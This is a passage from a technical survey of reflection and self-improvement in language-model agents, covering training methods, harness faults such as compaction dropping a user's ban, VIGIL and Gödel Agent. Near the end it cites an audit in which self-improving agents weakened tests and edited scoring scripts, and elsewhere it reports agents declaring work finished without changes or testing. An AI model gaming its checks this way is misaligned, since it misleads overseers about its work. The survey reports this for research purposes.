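Light and colleagues also trained on single tasks that the model had failed 64 times out of 64. GRPO learns nothing from such a task, because all the attempts score the same. After 40 updates, ROFT reached success rates of 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. These rates are weak evidence of a new ability, because a model with a true success rate of 3% would fail 64 times in a row about one time in seven. The gain was much clearer on a task that began with 2 successes in 64, where the success rate rose to 12%.

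### Judging progress during a run

An explanation written after an attempt comes too late to help that attempt. An agent that could judge its progress during a run might change course in time. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, first tried to get such judgements by prompting. They asked each model to estimate its progress as a percentage before every action on 256 tasks in WebShop, the simulated store. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1.

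They then added example runs with progress estimates that the same model had made afterwards, knowing that the runs had succeeded. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Examples with random percentages and invented reasons gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so for GPT-5.1 more than half of the gain came from something other than the progress judgements.

Their training method, RePro, has the agent judge each step twice. While acting, it gives an online estimate $\tilde p_t$ between 0 and 1. After the run, it receives the list of its actions and the outcome, and gives a hindsight estimate $p_t$. Each step except the last earns an extra reward of

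$$0.1\,(p_{t+1} - p_t),$$

and further rewards encourage the online estimates to match the hindsight ones. The extra rewards for progress sum to $0.1\,(p_T - p_1)$, so they hardly change the total for a run. Their main effect is on which actions get the credit, because training also compares different actions taken from the same observation.

The next table gives success rates averaged over ten checkpoints late in training. The first column of results is for GiGPO, an agent training method related to GRPO, and the other columns are for methods that add to GiGPO.

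| Test and model | GiGPO | With a prompt to estimate progress | With a penalty for badly formatted estimates too | RePro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.8 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 76.1 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 79.7 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.4 | 78.5 | 88.1 | 96.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1 | 91.4 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
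| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 76.1 | 74.1 | 79.2 | 81.6 |

RePro did best in five of the six settings, and in the sixth, ALFWorld with the 7B model, a formatting penalty alone did as well. RePro starts with a warm-up on successful runs labelled by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4, which could explain some of its lead. When Ma and colleagues gave the WebShop models the warm-up and then ordinary GiGPO training, the models' best scores were still 4.7 to 6.6 points below RePro's.

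It is less clear whether the agents became better judges of progress. Ma and colleagues report that, for the 3B model, RePro's estimates separate successful runs from failed ones by 31.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the baseline's. But the RePro estimates were made with the outcome already known, while the baseline's were made during the run. RePro's prompt also tells the model to start its estimates near 0 and, if the run succeeded, to end near 100. Some estimates were still wrong. One agent, asked for a dress shirt, chose a Henley T-shirt and put its progress at 100%.

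### Learning from long improvement runs

SCoRe trains a single revision, but a coding or research agent may revise its work dozens of times. *AREX-2* (Qian, Li et al., 2026) trains a model on runs of this kind. The total improvement over a run is roughly $\bar r\,T^*$, where $\bar r$ is the average gain from a productive round of revision, which depends on how well the agent reflects, and $T^*$ is the number of productive rounds before the agent stalls.

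Qian and colleagues turned code repositories and programming problems into tasks with an automatic score. A teacher agent worked on each task for hours and received a score after every submission. They kept a run if its final score was high and it had followed the rules, even if many rounds had failed. They left the failures in the context but fine-tuned the base model, Qwen3.8-27B, only on the decisions that moved the work forward, such as diagnosing a failure or changing strategy.

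This is imitation, which failed in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, and the teacher's mistakes may still differ from the learner's. But the task is easier in one respect, because AREX-2 receives a score after each submission on coding problems and doesn't have to detect its failures on its own.

On Frontier-CS, a set of open-ended programming problems, AREX-2's average best score rose from 54.4 after one hour to 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached 44.7 after two hours. Since the best score so far can't fall, independent attempts would also produce a rising curve, and the paper doesn't compare AREX-2's results with those of independent attempts. AREX-2 also ran in a harness that Qian and colleagues had optimised, which may account for some of its lead.

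Another test separated the effect of training from that of outside help. It used MLE-bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, where the score is the percentage of competitions in which the agent earns a medal. "Skills" are short documents of advice that the harness places in the context.

| Model | Skills | Rounds | Medals, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | Standard | 28.8 |
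| Qwen3.8-27B | General | Standard | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General and task-specific | More | 68.2 |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | Standard | 75.8 |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | More | 81.8 |

Skills and extra rounds added 39.4 points without changing the weights. Training then added 13.6 points with the same skills and number of rounds. For a developer whose model hasn't had this training, better skills and more rounds would be the obvious place to start.

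AREX-2 also improved on tasks where it received no scores. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, accuracy rose from 64.8% at an average of 47 model calls to 84.0% at 143. The agent decided for itself whether to accept an answer, refine it or start again. It could still find new facts by searching, and checking a proposed answer is often easier than finding one. The earlier version's design relies on this difference, according to *AREX* (2026).

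Qian and colleagues attribute AREX-2's lead over the earlier AREX models to a general skill learned from code, because they added no new research tasks to the training data. But the models differ in size, and therefore in their starting weights, which could also explain the lead. Training Qwen3.8-27B on the old data alone would have given a better comparison.

### Better corrections or better first answers

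Training with reflection can improve an agent without making it better at correcting mistakes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, on five sets of maths problems. The models often kept checking an answer after they had reached it. Over 90% of these checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

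Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on solutions with different amounts of checking. Training on solutions with six successive answers gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on solutions that stopped at the first answer, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The solutions that stopped at the first answer were already correct, so the extra text mostly showed a right answer being confirmed and probably didn't teach the models to fix wrong ones. Their measure also excludes any error that a model corrects before it first states an answer.

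SCoRe shows a similar division. Its final accuracy on MATH was 11.8 points above the untrained model's first answer, and 7.4 of those points came from a better first answer. ROFT's whole gain comes from better attempts, since the agent never reviews its work at test time. *R³L* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents can learn to retry well. It tracked how much a retry after reflection improved on the original attempt. In most settings the gain was near zero at the start of training, but it later reached 60% to 80% of the original reward on ALFWorld and 15% on WebShop.

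These results count against some of the doubts about untrained self-correction. The SCoRe model improved its answers using only the question, its earlier answer and a fixed instruction, which should be impossible if revision needs outside information, as Tao and colleagues argue. But the net gain on MATH was 22 problems out of 500, on a model that Google has long since replaced. The 2026 agents are not a repeat of this test, because they receive tool results or other observations while they work.

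### Where the outside signal enters

In every one of these methods, outside information shaped the training. What changes is when it enters.

| Method | What the reflection is about | Outside signal in training | Outside information in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | One answer | An answer checker or unit tests | None |
| ROFT | One whole attempt | Tool output and, by default, the final test verdict | Tool output |
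| RePro | Progress at each step | The outcome of the run | The environment's observations |
| AREX-2 | The current solution and what to change next | Scores after each round and at the end | Scores on coding tasks, search results on research questions |

ROFT seems to depend least on a grader's verdict. When Light and colleagues withheld the final test results from the model as it wrote its explanations, the trained agent solved 246 of the 500 tasks, as many as when the model saw those results. The record still contained any tests that the agent had run itself. Light and colleagues also needed a grader to select the 767 training tasks, which the model had solved in some of three attempts but not all.

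Removing the grader would be riskier. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that this kind of training depends heavily on the quality of the filter, and that a model that both writes and judges its training data can amplify its own biases. ROFT does not filter out false explanations, so it trains wrong diagnoses into the weights as readily as right ones. A wrong diagnosis is harder to find in the weights than in a file of lessons.

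None of the four trains a model to judge its harness. AREX-2 comes closest, because Qian and colleagues wanted the model to take over decisions that harnesses usually make, such as when to retry and what to keep. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), another survey, describes how planning, tool use and memory are moving more widely from the surrounding software into the model's weights. But a model that takes over some of the harness's work doesn't necessarily examine the rest. AREX-2 revises programs and research answers, but people wrote the rules for its rounds and chose how it would receive skills.

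ROFT's set-up would hide the fault in the `load` example. Light and colleagues turned compaction off, so their agent never lost an instruction to a summary. If it had, the explaining model could have seen that the agent broke the ban, because it receives the user's original request separately. But it is asked about an assumption or decision in the agent's own attempt, so the likely lesson would be to leave public interfaces alone. The record it reads also omits what the harness removed from the agent's context, and code cuts each thought, action and observation to 600 characters.

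## What separates task-level from pipeline-level reflection

Nearly all the methods described so far judge an answer, an attempt or the progress of a run, and leave the harness as its developers wrote it. In *VIGIL*, Cruz (2025) writes that most reflective agents reason only about task behaviour and "do not reflect on their own internal pipeline or state transitions". VIGIL is a program that supervises another agent by reading its logs and proposing repairs to its prompt and code.

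Cruz makes the claim in one sentence of a review of related work, citing Self-Refine, Reflexion and Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of human behaviour, but did not count how many systems the claim fits. It fits Reflexion closely. Shinn and colleagues define the agent's policy, the part that learning can improve, as its memory and the model's parameters, which excludes the rest of the harness.

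Exceptions already existed, though. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had described an agent that rewrites its own running code. Live-SWE-agent, a 2025 system covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while it works on a software issue. Cruz cites neither. In *The Silent Scholar Problem*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) criticize reflective agents for different reasons, objecting that they never share what they learn and that simple rules of thumb decide when they reflect. Cruz's sentence is best read as a fair description of the best-known methods, but its wording is too loose to determine whether it covers a given system.

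### What the critique reads and what it may change

Task-level and pipeline-level reflection differ in their inputs and in what they may change. Task-level reflection takes answers, actions or plans as input and changes later outputs or stored notes. Pipeline-level reflection uses evidence about the harness or its state transitions to change the harness.

O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, gives a definition of the harness that helps here. Let $s_t$ be the state of a run at turn $t$. A prompt function $p$ turns the state into the text that the model $M$ receives, the model returns a completion $c_t$, and a harness function $h$ computes the next state:

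$$c_t \sim M(p(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = h(s_t, c_t).$$

Task-level reflection changes the contents of $s$, such as a draft, a note or a file, while pipeline-level reflection replaces $p$ or $h$. $h$ includes running a tool, trimming its output and compacting the history. In the `load` example, $h$ took a state that contained the user's ban and returned one that didn't.

| Method | What the critique reads | What its result may change |
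|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The task and the latest output | The next output |
| Critic in a copy of the environment | The run so far and the live environment | The agent's next steps |
| Reflexion | The trace, the score and earlier lessons | Up to three stored lessons |
| ACE | Traces and the playbook | Playbook entries |
| ROFT | A shortened record of the run, the code changes and the test results | The model's weights |
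| VIGIL | Another agent's event log and source code | Part of that agent's prompt and, if someone applies the patches, its code |

This report groups ROFT with the task-level methods because its critique concerns the attempt and it leaves the harness unchanged. It doesn't fit that definition neatly, though, because it doesn't change notes either.

A system may also be able to read more than it is allowed to change. Shah and Kathrotia describe a generation of optimizers that read traces many turns long, where harness faults can show up, but edit only prompts, parameters or the connections between agents. They cannot change compaction, tool wrappers, control loops or final checks. Such an optimizer might well discover that summaries lose instructions, but it could only ask the model to write better summaries.

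Permission to edit the harness also comes in degrees. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with two harnesses. The evolving system could edit the source code of one, MiniSWE. For the other, OpenAI's Codex, it could change prompts, skills, configuration and the software that calls Codex from outside, but not Codex's internal code. If the compaction code had a fault, the system could repair it directly in the first case. In the second, it could perhaps work around the fault, for instance with an outer program that resends the user's request after every compaction.

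The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction in robotics. It contrasts robots that practise one task, resetting the scene and adjusting coordinates, scripts or failure notes between trials, with systems that revise the perception, control and verification shared by all their tasks. Practising one task improves performance on the rehearsed layout, but what the robot learns can fail when the layout changes. Similarly, the Reflexion lesson about the lamp on desk 1 was useful only in the same room.

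### Reflection in the older, stricter sense

Long before language model agents existed, computer scientists used the word "reflection" in a narrower sense. A program normally has no access to its interpreter, the software that carries out its instructions. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, calls the interpreter part of the "tacit background" against which a program works. Smith designed 3-LISP, a version of the language Lisp that gives programs access to this background. At any point, a 3-LISP program can obtain a description of its own execution, including the current values of its variables and the work that remains. If the program changes that description, execution continues from the changed version.

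Smith compares this with a canoeist who capsizes and works out that leaning downstream would have prevented it. The canoeist has to remember what happened just before the spill to reach that conclusion, and has to lean downstream next time to benefit from it. Reflection therefore has to draw on information about past actions and affect later ones.

*Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (Maes, 1987) defines reflection as computation by a system about its own computation, "and by that possibly affecting" it. The system must hold a representation of itself that is causally connected to it, meaning that a change in either produces a matching change in the other. Maes illustrates this connection with a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves.

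This is a much higher standard than self-description. An agent might correctly write in its notes that its harness summarises old turns when the context fills up, but deleting that note would not stop the summaries. The harness's source code both describes the harness and makes it run, so an agent that can edit the code in use has the connection Maes asks for. Maes makes this point about Lisp interpreters written in Lisp, where the same text describes the system and implements it, so the description always matches the implementation.

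Maes also describes a looser form, declarative reflection, in which the self-representation consists of statements that the system should satisfy, such as a limit on time or memory. The interpreter has to find a way to satisfy them, and Maes considered it an open question how far anyone could build such systems. A fair modern counterpart is a coding agent's instruction file, which states how the agent should behave and leaves the model to work out what that requires at each step. The connection between the file and the agent's behavior is only as reliable as the model's ability to follow instructions.

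Gödel Agent comes close to the strict sense. It runs as a Python program that can inspect its own variables, functions and classes in memory and replace them while it runs. The model chooses among four basic actions: read the agent's own code, test the current version on the task, rewrite the code, and start another round of improvement. Yin and colleagues contrast this with agents that improve by a fixed procedure. If $\pi_t$ is the agent's way of solving tasks, $r_t$ its score and $I$ the procedure for improving it, then such agents follow

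$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t),$$

with $I$ the same every time. In Gödel Agent, $I$ also receives its own code and a stated goal, and each round can produce a new $I$ along with a new $\pi$. The next round then uses the rewritten procedure.

Yin and colleagues classify Self-Refine and Reflexion as hand-designed agents, a third and more rigid category in which the routines stay as people wrote them. This agrees with Cruz's claim, although the classification comes from the designers of a rival method.

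### Hard cases

Suppose a call to a calendar service times out and the agent calls it again. If the model read the error and decided that a second try was worthwhile, this is task-level reflection, because it changed only the next action. If the harness automatically repeats every failed call, there is no reflection, because the run involved no judgment. Reflection is pipeline-level when an agent reviews many runs, concludes that the service often fails briefly, and adds the automatic retry to the harness. The user sees the same second call in each case, so behaviour alone doesn't show which one occurred.

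A reminder agent that has sent a message an hour late might store the note "always use UTC" for later tasks. UTC is the standard world time that programs use to avoid confusion between time zones. Storing the note is task-level reflection because the note is text in the agent's state. Adding a function that converts every timestamp before the scheduler receives it changes the harness. VIGIL proposed both a line for the agent's prompt and a conversion function for its code.

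The line in the prompt is hard to classify. Adding it edits the harness, because standing instructions are part of the harness, but putting the same words in a notes file does not, even though the model may receive identical text in either case. It seems reasonable to count the prompt line as a harness edit, but the weakest kind, since it works only when the model follows it, whereas the function takes effect wherever the code calls it. The critiques also draw on different information. "The reminder was late" is a judgement about an outcome, while "the scheduler writes local time and the server expects UTC" is a judgement about how two parts of the pipeline exchange data.

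**Self-RAG.** Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching relevant passages and placing them in a model's context before it answers. Ordinary RAG systems fetch passages for every question. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide when it needs passages and to grade both the passages and its own answer. The model does this by writing special tokens within its text. One kind marks whether to retrieve, and the others grade whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written, and how useful the answer is on a scale from 1 to 5.

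The training labels came from GPT-4, which graded between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of token. A critic model learned to imitate those grades and inserted the tokens into about 150,000 training texts, and the final model learned to produce them itself. In use, the software retrieves passages when the model's probability of asking for them exceeds a threshold. The model drafts a next sentence for each passage $d$, and the software ranks the drafts by

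$$p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + \sum_G w_G\, s_G,$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ the new sentence, $y_{<t}$ the text before it, $s_G$ the normalised probability of the best grade of kind $G$, and $w_G$ a weight. The default weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness, and the threshold for most tasks is 0.2.

Self-RAG worked well for its time. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 54.9% correctly. The same base model, trained on the same data without the tokens and given retrieved passages at test time, scored 48.7%. Researchers still use Self-RAG as a baseline, as in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026).

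Self-RAG reflects at the task level, even though the model's judgement determines what enters its context, which is a state transition. The model only selects a transition that the software already allows, or in O'Connor's terms, chooses "among a fixed menu of successor states". Developers set the retrieval threshold and the weights, and the model never evaluates them. When Asai and colleagues gave more weight to support, citations became more accurate and the writing less fluent, and people had to choose between the two. Corrective RAG, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, is similar. A separate evaluator grades the retrieved documents, and if it finds none of them correct, the system follows a branch that a developer wrote and searches the web instead. Self-RAG would reflect at the pipeline level if it reviewed a few hundred of its answers, found that it was retrieving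 too rarely, and lowered its own threshold.

**A coding agent assigned to its own harness.** A coding agent can work on its own harness as it would on any other repository. Suppose an engineer reports that compaction drops users' restrictions and asks the agent to fix it. The engineer has made the diagnosis, and any self-critique by the agent would concern its patch. The fix is therefore not pipeline-level reflection, even though reading and changing the harness seems to satisfy both parts of the definition. The same edit would be pipeline-level reflection if the agent had found the fault by reading records of its own runs.

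An agent can even write a whole new harness without reflecting. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent implements a new coding agent from a written specification, and the new agent then implements the same specification again. The specification describes what an agent should be, and the procedure doesn't require the agent to examine how its own runs went wrong.

When an agent patches its harness in a repository, the process already running doesn't change, so the agent finishes its job in the old harness. The patch takes effect only when someone starts the new version. Gödel Agent avoids this delay by patching its code in memory.

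O'Connor goes further and removes almost all of the fixed pipeline. In self-programmed execution, each model completion is a program that determines what text the next call receives, and the harness only runs it. O'Connor built a Lisp dialect called SPELL for this. Six recent models, none trained on SPELL, each solved at least 12 of 32 terminal tasks with it. GPT-5.4 used SPELL mainly to discard tool results it no longer needed, and used about a quarter as many tokens as in Codex's ordinary harness.

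That agent controls its state transitions but doesn't necessarily judge them. SPELL's instructions told the model when to discard text, and GPT-5.4 rarely wrote more elaborate control programs unless a test required them. On the `load` task, a SPELL agent could copy the user's request word for word into every later turn, or drop the ban just as the old harness did. If it dropped the ban, the mistake would be in a program the model wrote, so the model could in principle find it through ordinary criticism of its own output.

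### How VIGIL works

VIGIL runs separately from the agent it supervises. The agent logs each action as an event with a time, kind, status and details such as the length of a delay. VIGIL makes one pass over up to 500 recent events, usually from the last 24 hours. Cruz describes each pass as manually triggered, so it is closer to a periodic inspection than to continuous monitoring.

VIGIL uses fixed, handwritten rules rather than a language model to turn each event into an "emotion" with a direction, an intensity between 0 and 1, and a cause. A success may become relief, and a reminder that fails with a three-minute delay may become frustration with an intensity of 0.9. Cruz says that VIGIL has no emotions in the human sense. The labels work as severity scores.

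VIGIL stores the scores in a file called EmoBank. It ignores most entries below 0.25 and merges repeats that occur within five minutes. Older entries count for less, with a default half-life of 12 hours:

$$I_{\text{decayed}} = I \cdot 0.5^{\Delta t/12},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the age of the entry in hours. The diagnosis step then sorts recent entries into strengths, opportunities and failures, which Cruz calls roses, buds and thorns. Frustration or anxiety of at least 0.4 counts as a thorn. If this step uses decayed scores, an entry of 0.9 stops counting after about 14 hours, so a serious fault that happens once a day could be invisible for much of the time.

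VIGIL writes two kinds of proposal from the diagnosis. The first is a new version of the agent's prompt, where VIGIL may change only a marked adaptive section. It discards the draft if the section that defines the agent's core identity differs by even one byte. The second is a code patch. VIGIL searches the agent's source code for likely trouble spots, chooses a repair strategy, and writes the patch with an explanation for reviewers, but it doesn't edit the code itself.

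A small state machine fixes the order of VIGIL's steps: update EmoBank, diagnose, write the prompt, write the patch. If a model running VIGIL requests a patch before the diagnosis exists, the software raises an error. This keeps the model from inventing its own procedure, and it also makes VIGIL's pipeline as fixed as Reflexion's.

VIGIL relies very little on a language model's judgement. Ordinary code scores the events, sets the thresholds and selects the strategy, while the model mainly contributes broader reasoning and the text of the patch. So although VIGIL reads and makes changes at the pipeline level, it is weak evidence that language models can diagnose a harness.

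### The reminder case

Cruz tested VIGIL on Robin-A, a synthetic agent built for the test. Robin-A scheduled reminders and displayed a message confirming each one. In all 12 events in its log, the confirmation appeared before the server had acknowledged the reminder. The acknowledgement took 97 seconds on average. The log also mixed local times with UTC.

VIGIL proposed new prompt instructions to wait for the acknowledgement, use UTC, retry a failed call once and report repeated failures clearly. Its patch added functions for the same purposes. After the changes, premature confirmations fell from 12 to 0, the mean delay from 97 seconds to 8, and strong frustration entries from 8 to 0.

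The drop to zero is real but almost guaranteed, because the code now withholds the message until an acknowledgement arrives. The frustration count is VIGIL's own score, so its fall mostly repeats the other two results. The shorter delay is harder to explain, since waiting for a server, converting timestamps and retrying after failures shouldn't make the server answer twelve times faster. Cruz notes that the mixed timestamps had made delays unreliable to compute, so part of the original 97 seconds may have been measurement error.

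A bigger weakness is that VIGIL came with repair strategies for the faults Robin-A had. One covered UTC scheduling and holding back confirmations until an acknowledgement arrives, and another covered retries. The log also seems to have already marked the messages as failures, because the main thorn was named `reminder.toast:fail` and VIGIL forms such names from an event's kind and status. The test shows that the parts of VIGIL work together, but not whether VIGIL could find a fault that its author had not anticipated. Cruz also didn't compare it with a simple alert rule or with a model given the same log and code.

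### The fault in VIGIL's own diagnostic tool

During the same case, the diagnosis step crashed because one function passed another the argument `hours` twice. VIGIL recorded the error, suggested two ways to fix the call, and produced a provisional diagnosis from the entries it had already stored. After the repair, the whole sequence finished. Cruz considers this the most notable result because VIGIL had examined its own pipeline as well as Robin-A's.

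VIGIL read evidence about its own pipeline but did not change the pipeline. Cruz reports that someone "manually corrected" the call by following VIGIL's recommendation, but writes about a page later that the recovery needed no external intervention. The diagnosis was also fairly easy, because Python's error message named both the function and the duplicated argument. VIGIL would have had no comparable evidence for a fault that produces wrong output without an error message, such as a badly chosen threshold.

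A supervisor always has parts that it does not examine. Smith observed that when reflection makes part of the background explicit, a new background takes its place. In VIGIL, the new background is the scoring rules and stage order. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a system that reflects one level higher. After each task, it reviews the record of how it improved its harness and stores what it learned for the next round of improvement. The rules for that review then become the background.

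VIGIL would probably miss the fault in the `load` example. Its rules would score the successful edits and passing tests as relief, so there would be no thorn to repair. Even if the harness logged its compactions, VIGIL could catch the fault only if someone wrote a rule that treats a missing restriction as a failure.

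## Why reflection usually stops at the task

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests five reasons why most agents reflect on the task but not the harness. A critic may see too little of the run's state, lack permission to change code, be unable to tell what caused a failure, earn no credit for finding out, or know too little about itself. The studies mostly show that these difficulties exist. The link to developers' decisions to stop at the task is an inference, because developers were not asked about it in any of the studies.

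| Explanation | Documented | Inferred | Lasting obstacle or design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Agents miss defects that their tools don't show, and incomplete traces hide causes | Agents overlook harness faults for the same reason | Design choice |
| Permission | The best-known methods let a critique change only text | Critics would diagnose the harness more often if they could repair it | Mostly a design choice |
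| Cause | Models often blame the wrong step and sometimes invent failures | This difficulty discouraged developers from trying | Lasting for single runs, smaller across many runs |
| Scoring | Many benchmarks score only the finished task, and many comparisons hold the harness fixed | This steered researchers towards the task | Design choice |
| Self-knowledge | Models predict their own behaviour imperfectly, and their written reasoning can omit what they did | Diagnosing a harness requires such knowledge | Lasting for the model's internals, but irrelevant to most harness faults |

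### Visibility: the critic sees part of the state

A critic can judge only what its context contains or its tools can show it, and both leave out much of a run's state. Even an excellent critic will miss a fault that appears only in the part left out.

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPresenter*, found this problem in agents that make slides. The agent writes HTML, but the user sees the finished slide. The HTML can look correct even when text runs off the slide, elements overlap, or an image is missing. Zheng and colleagues call this "state mismatch" and argue that an agent can't correct it by thinking harder about its HTML.

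In DeepPresenter, a Researcher agent gathers material and writes a manuscript, and a Presenter agent turns it into slides. Both can call a tool named `inspect`, which renders a slide as an image for the Presenter and returns facts about the manuscript for the Researcher, such as the number of slides, the language, and whether the image files exist. The agent then notes any defects and edits its work.

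Zheng and colleagues tested the system with and without the tool on 128 tasks. Fixed rules checked whether the output met the user's constraints on slide count, language and aspect ratio, while GPT-5 scored content and style. All scores run from 0 to 5.

| Model and version | Constraints | Content | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with inspection | 4.70 | 4.25 | 4.37 | 4.44 |
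| Gemini 3 Pro, without | 4.52 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.32 |
| DeepPresenter-9B, with inspection | 4.77 | 3.52 | 4.29 | 4.19 |
| DeepPresenter-9B, without | 4.21 | 3.23 | 4.01 | 3.82 |

The tool helped both models, the small one about three times as much. But the gains don't closely match the explanation. Overlapping text and poor contrast should mainly lower the style score, yet about half of each model's total loss was in constraints. The Researcher's report on slide count and language may have mattered as much as the Presenter's view of the slides.

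Even agents that could see their slides reported fewer defects than a separate critic did. When Zheng and colleagues generated training runs, they gave the rendered slides to a critic that was the same model with a fresh context. Over 300 runs, the critic reported 308 layout defects and 101 rendering defects, while the agents reported 212 and 43. Some of these reports may be false alarms. Still, a small model trained on runs with the critic scored 4.02, compared with 3.94 for one trained on runs without it.

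DeepPresenter's agents reflect only at the task level because they inspect their slides and not their harness. Zheng and colleagues, not the agents, found the blind spot and fixed it by adding a tool. Extending this result to harness faults is an inference, but Shah and Kathrotia report supporting evidence. Programs that tried to improve a harness made little progress when they received only scores or short summaries of single runs. They could find faults that recurred across dozens of runs when they could search a folder of raw traces, earlier harness code and the differences between versions.

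The best objection is that developers decide what a critic can see, because a harness can save any text it sends to the model. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small program that sits between an agent and its model and records every request and response. The program requires no change to the agent.

Saving every context in full can take a lot of space. If each turn adds 4,000 tokens, a 30-turn run has 120,000 tokens of history, but its 30 saved contexts total 1.86 million because each one repeats the earlier turns. A harness can avoid most of this by recording only what it removes or rewrites. In the `load` example, one log entry showing the user's request before and after compaction would have made the lost ban visible. Harness designers can therefore choose to make such losses visible, and doing so takes fairly little storage.

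### Permission: a critique can change only text

Even if a critic in Reflexion or ACE detects that compaction drops the user's restrictions, it can only write advice for working around the fault, and the workaround fails whenever the model forgets or ignores that advice.

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much text alone can improve an agent. They started with a 142-line harness that ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on software bugs for at most 12 turns. In most runs the agent used up its turns rereading large files, whose contents the harness never shortened. In others it declared the job finished without changing anything. A stronger model then read traces from a set of development tasks and wrote a file of rules for the agent. The first rule forbade finishing with no changes or with untested ones.

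The rule had no visible benefit. On 20 tasks from a code repository not used in development, the agent stopped without verifying its work in 6 runs, compared with 3 before. Over all 40 test tasks, it solved 1 instead of 2. These counts are too small to show that the rules did harm, but the roughly correct diagnosis did not fix the problem. When the stronger model could instead edit the harness code, it prevented runs from ending without changes and a successful test. Unverified stops fell to zero on the same 20 tasks, and the agent solved 16 of the 40.

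That difference reflects more than the choice between text and code. The code version also shortened old tool output, which no written rule could have done, and Shah and Kathrotia checked each edit on separate tasks before accepting it. They also used about four times as many trial runs in the search. Their experiment supports the claim that some diagnoses need code, but not that code is always the better place for a rule.

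A stronger model may also follow text that a weaker one ignores. When Shah and Kathrotia gave the same rules to Gemini 4 Argon, it solved 6 of the 40 tasks, compared with 4 without them. On the unfamiliar repository, it never stopped without verifying its work, with or without the rules. Code may therefore become less necessary as models get better at following instructions. But a model still can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context, or recover output that a tool has cut.

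The best-known methods clearly restrict critiques to text, since their designs specify where the critique goes. This restriction may also discourage diagnosis, but that is less certain. A prompt that asks for a lesson to use on the next attempt will probably produce advice about the task, because advice about the harness would have no effect. None of the experiments above tested this by giving the same critic different permissions and comparing its diagnoses.

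Developers can lift the restriction by giving an agent access to its harness code, as they did in several systems built in 2026, but they have good reason to keep part of it. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which self-improving agents weakened tests and edited scoring scripts that they had permission to change. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the grader, logs and permission settings out of the agent's reach. Under those rules, a critic could repair compaction but could only report a fault in the grader.

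### Cause: one failure has several possible explanations

A run may fail because the model made a random slip, the task is beyond the model's ability, or the harness has a fault. The agent can try again after a slip, but a task that is too hard needs a better model, and a faulty harness needs repair. An agent that can't tell which of these caused the failure might reasonably limit itself to another attempt.

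Some invented figures show how little one failure reveals. Suppose a harness fault makes the agent fail every time on 5% of tasks, and another 20% are beyond the model. On the remaining 75%, the agent fails 30% of the time by chance. After $n$ failures in $n$ attempts at one task, the probability of a harness fault is

$$P(\text{harness} \mid n) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.3^n}.$$

| Explanation | After one failure | After four failures in a row |
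|---|---|---|
| Random slip | 47% | 2% |
| Task beyond the model | 42% | 78% |
| Harness fault | 11% | 20% |

If an agent keeps failing when it retries a task, that nearly rules out a one-off mistake. But retrying hardly helps to tell whether the model is too weak or the harness is faulty, because either can cause repeated failures. To find out which, someone has to look at what happened during the runs.

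Shah and Kathrotia give a rule for deciding whether the harness or the model caused a failure. The harness is at fault if a problem in it, such as a rejected edit or a lost instruction, caused the failed run even though the model had identified the right file or fix in its reasoning or solved the task on at least one retry. The model is at fault if its tool calls ran properly, everything it had observed stayed in its context, and every attempt still failed on the substance of the task. In that case the system should leave the harness unchanged.

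The rule leaves some cases open. A model may succeed on a retry when nothing in the harness explains the first failure, which suggests a slip. A run can also combine a harness fault with a task beyond the model's ability, so repairing the harness doesn't help. Applying the rule also requires good records. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, its moves looked like poor exploration. The rule would have pointed to the harness only after someone checked whether the model's earlier observations were still in its context. Shah and Kathrotia test complete systems for improving a harness, but they don't measure how often this rule gives the right answer.

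### Repairs for failures that never happened

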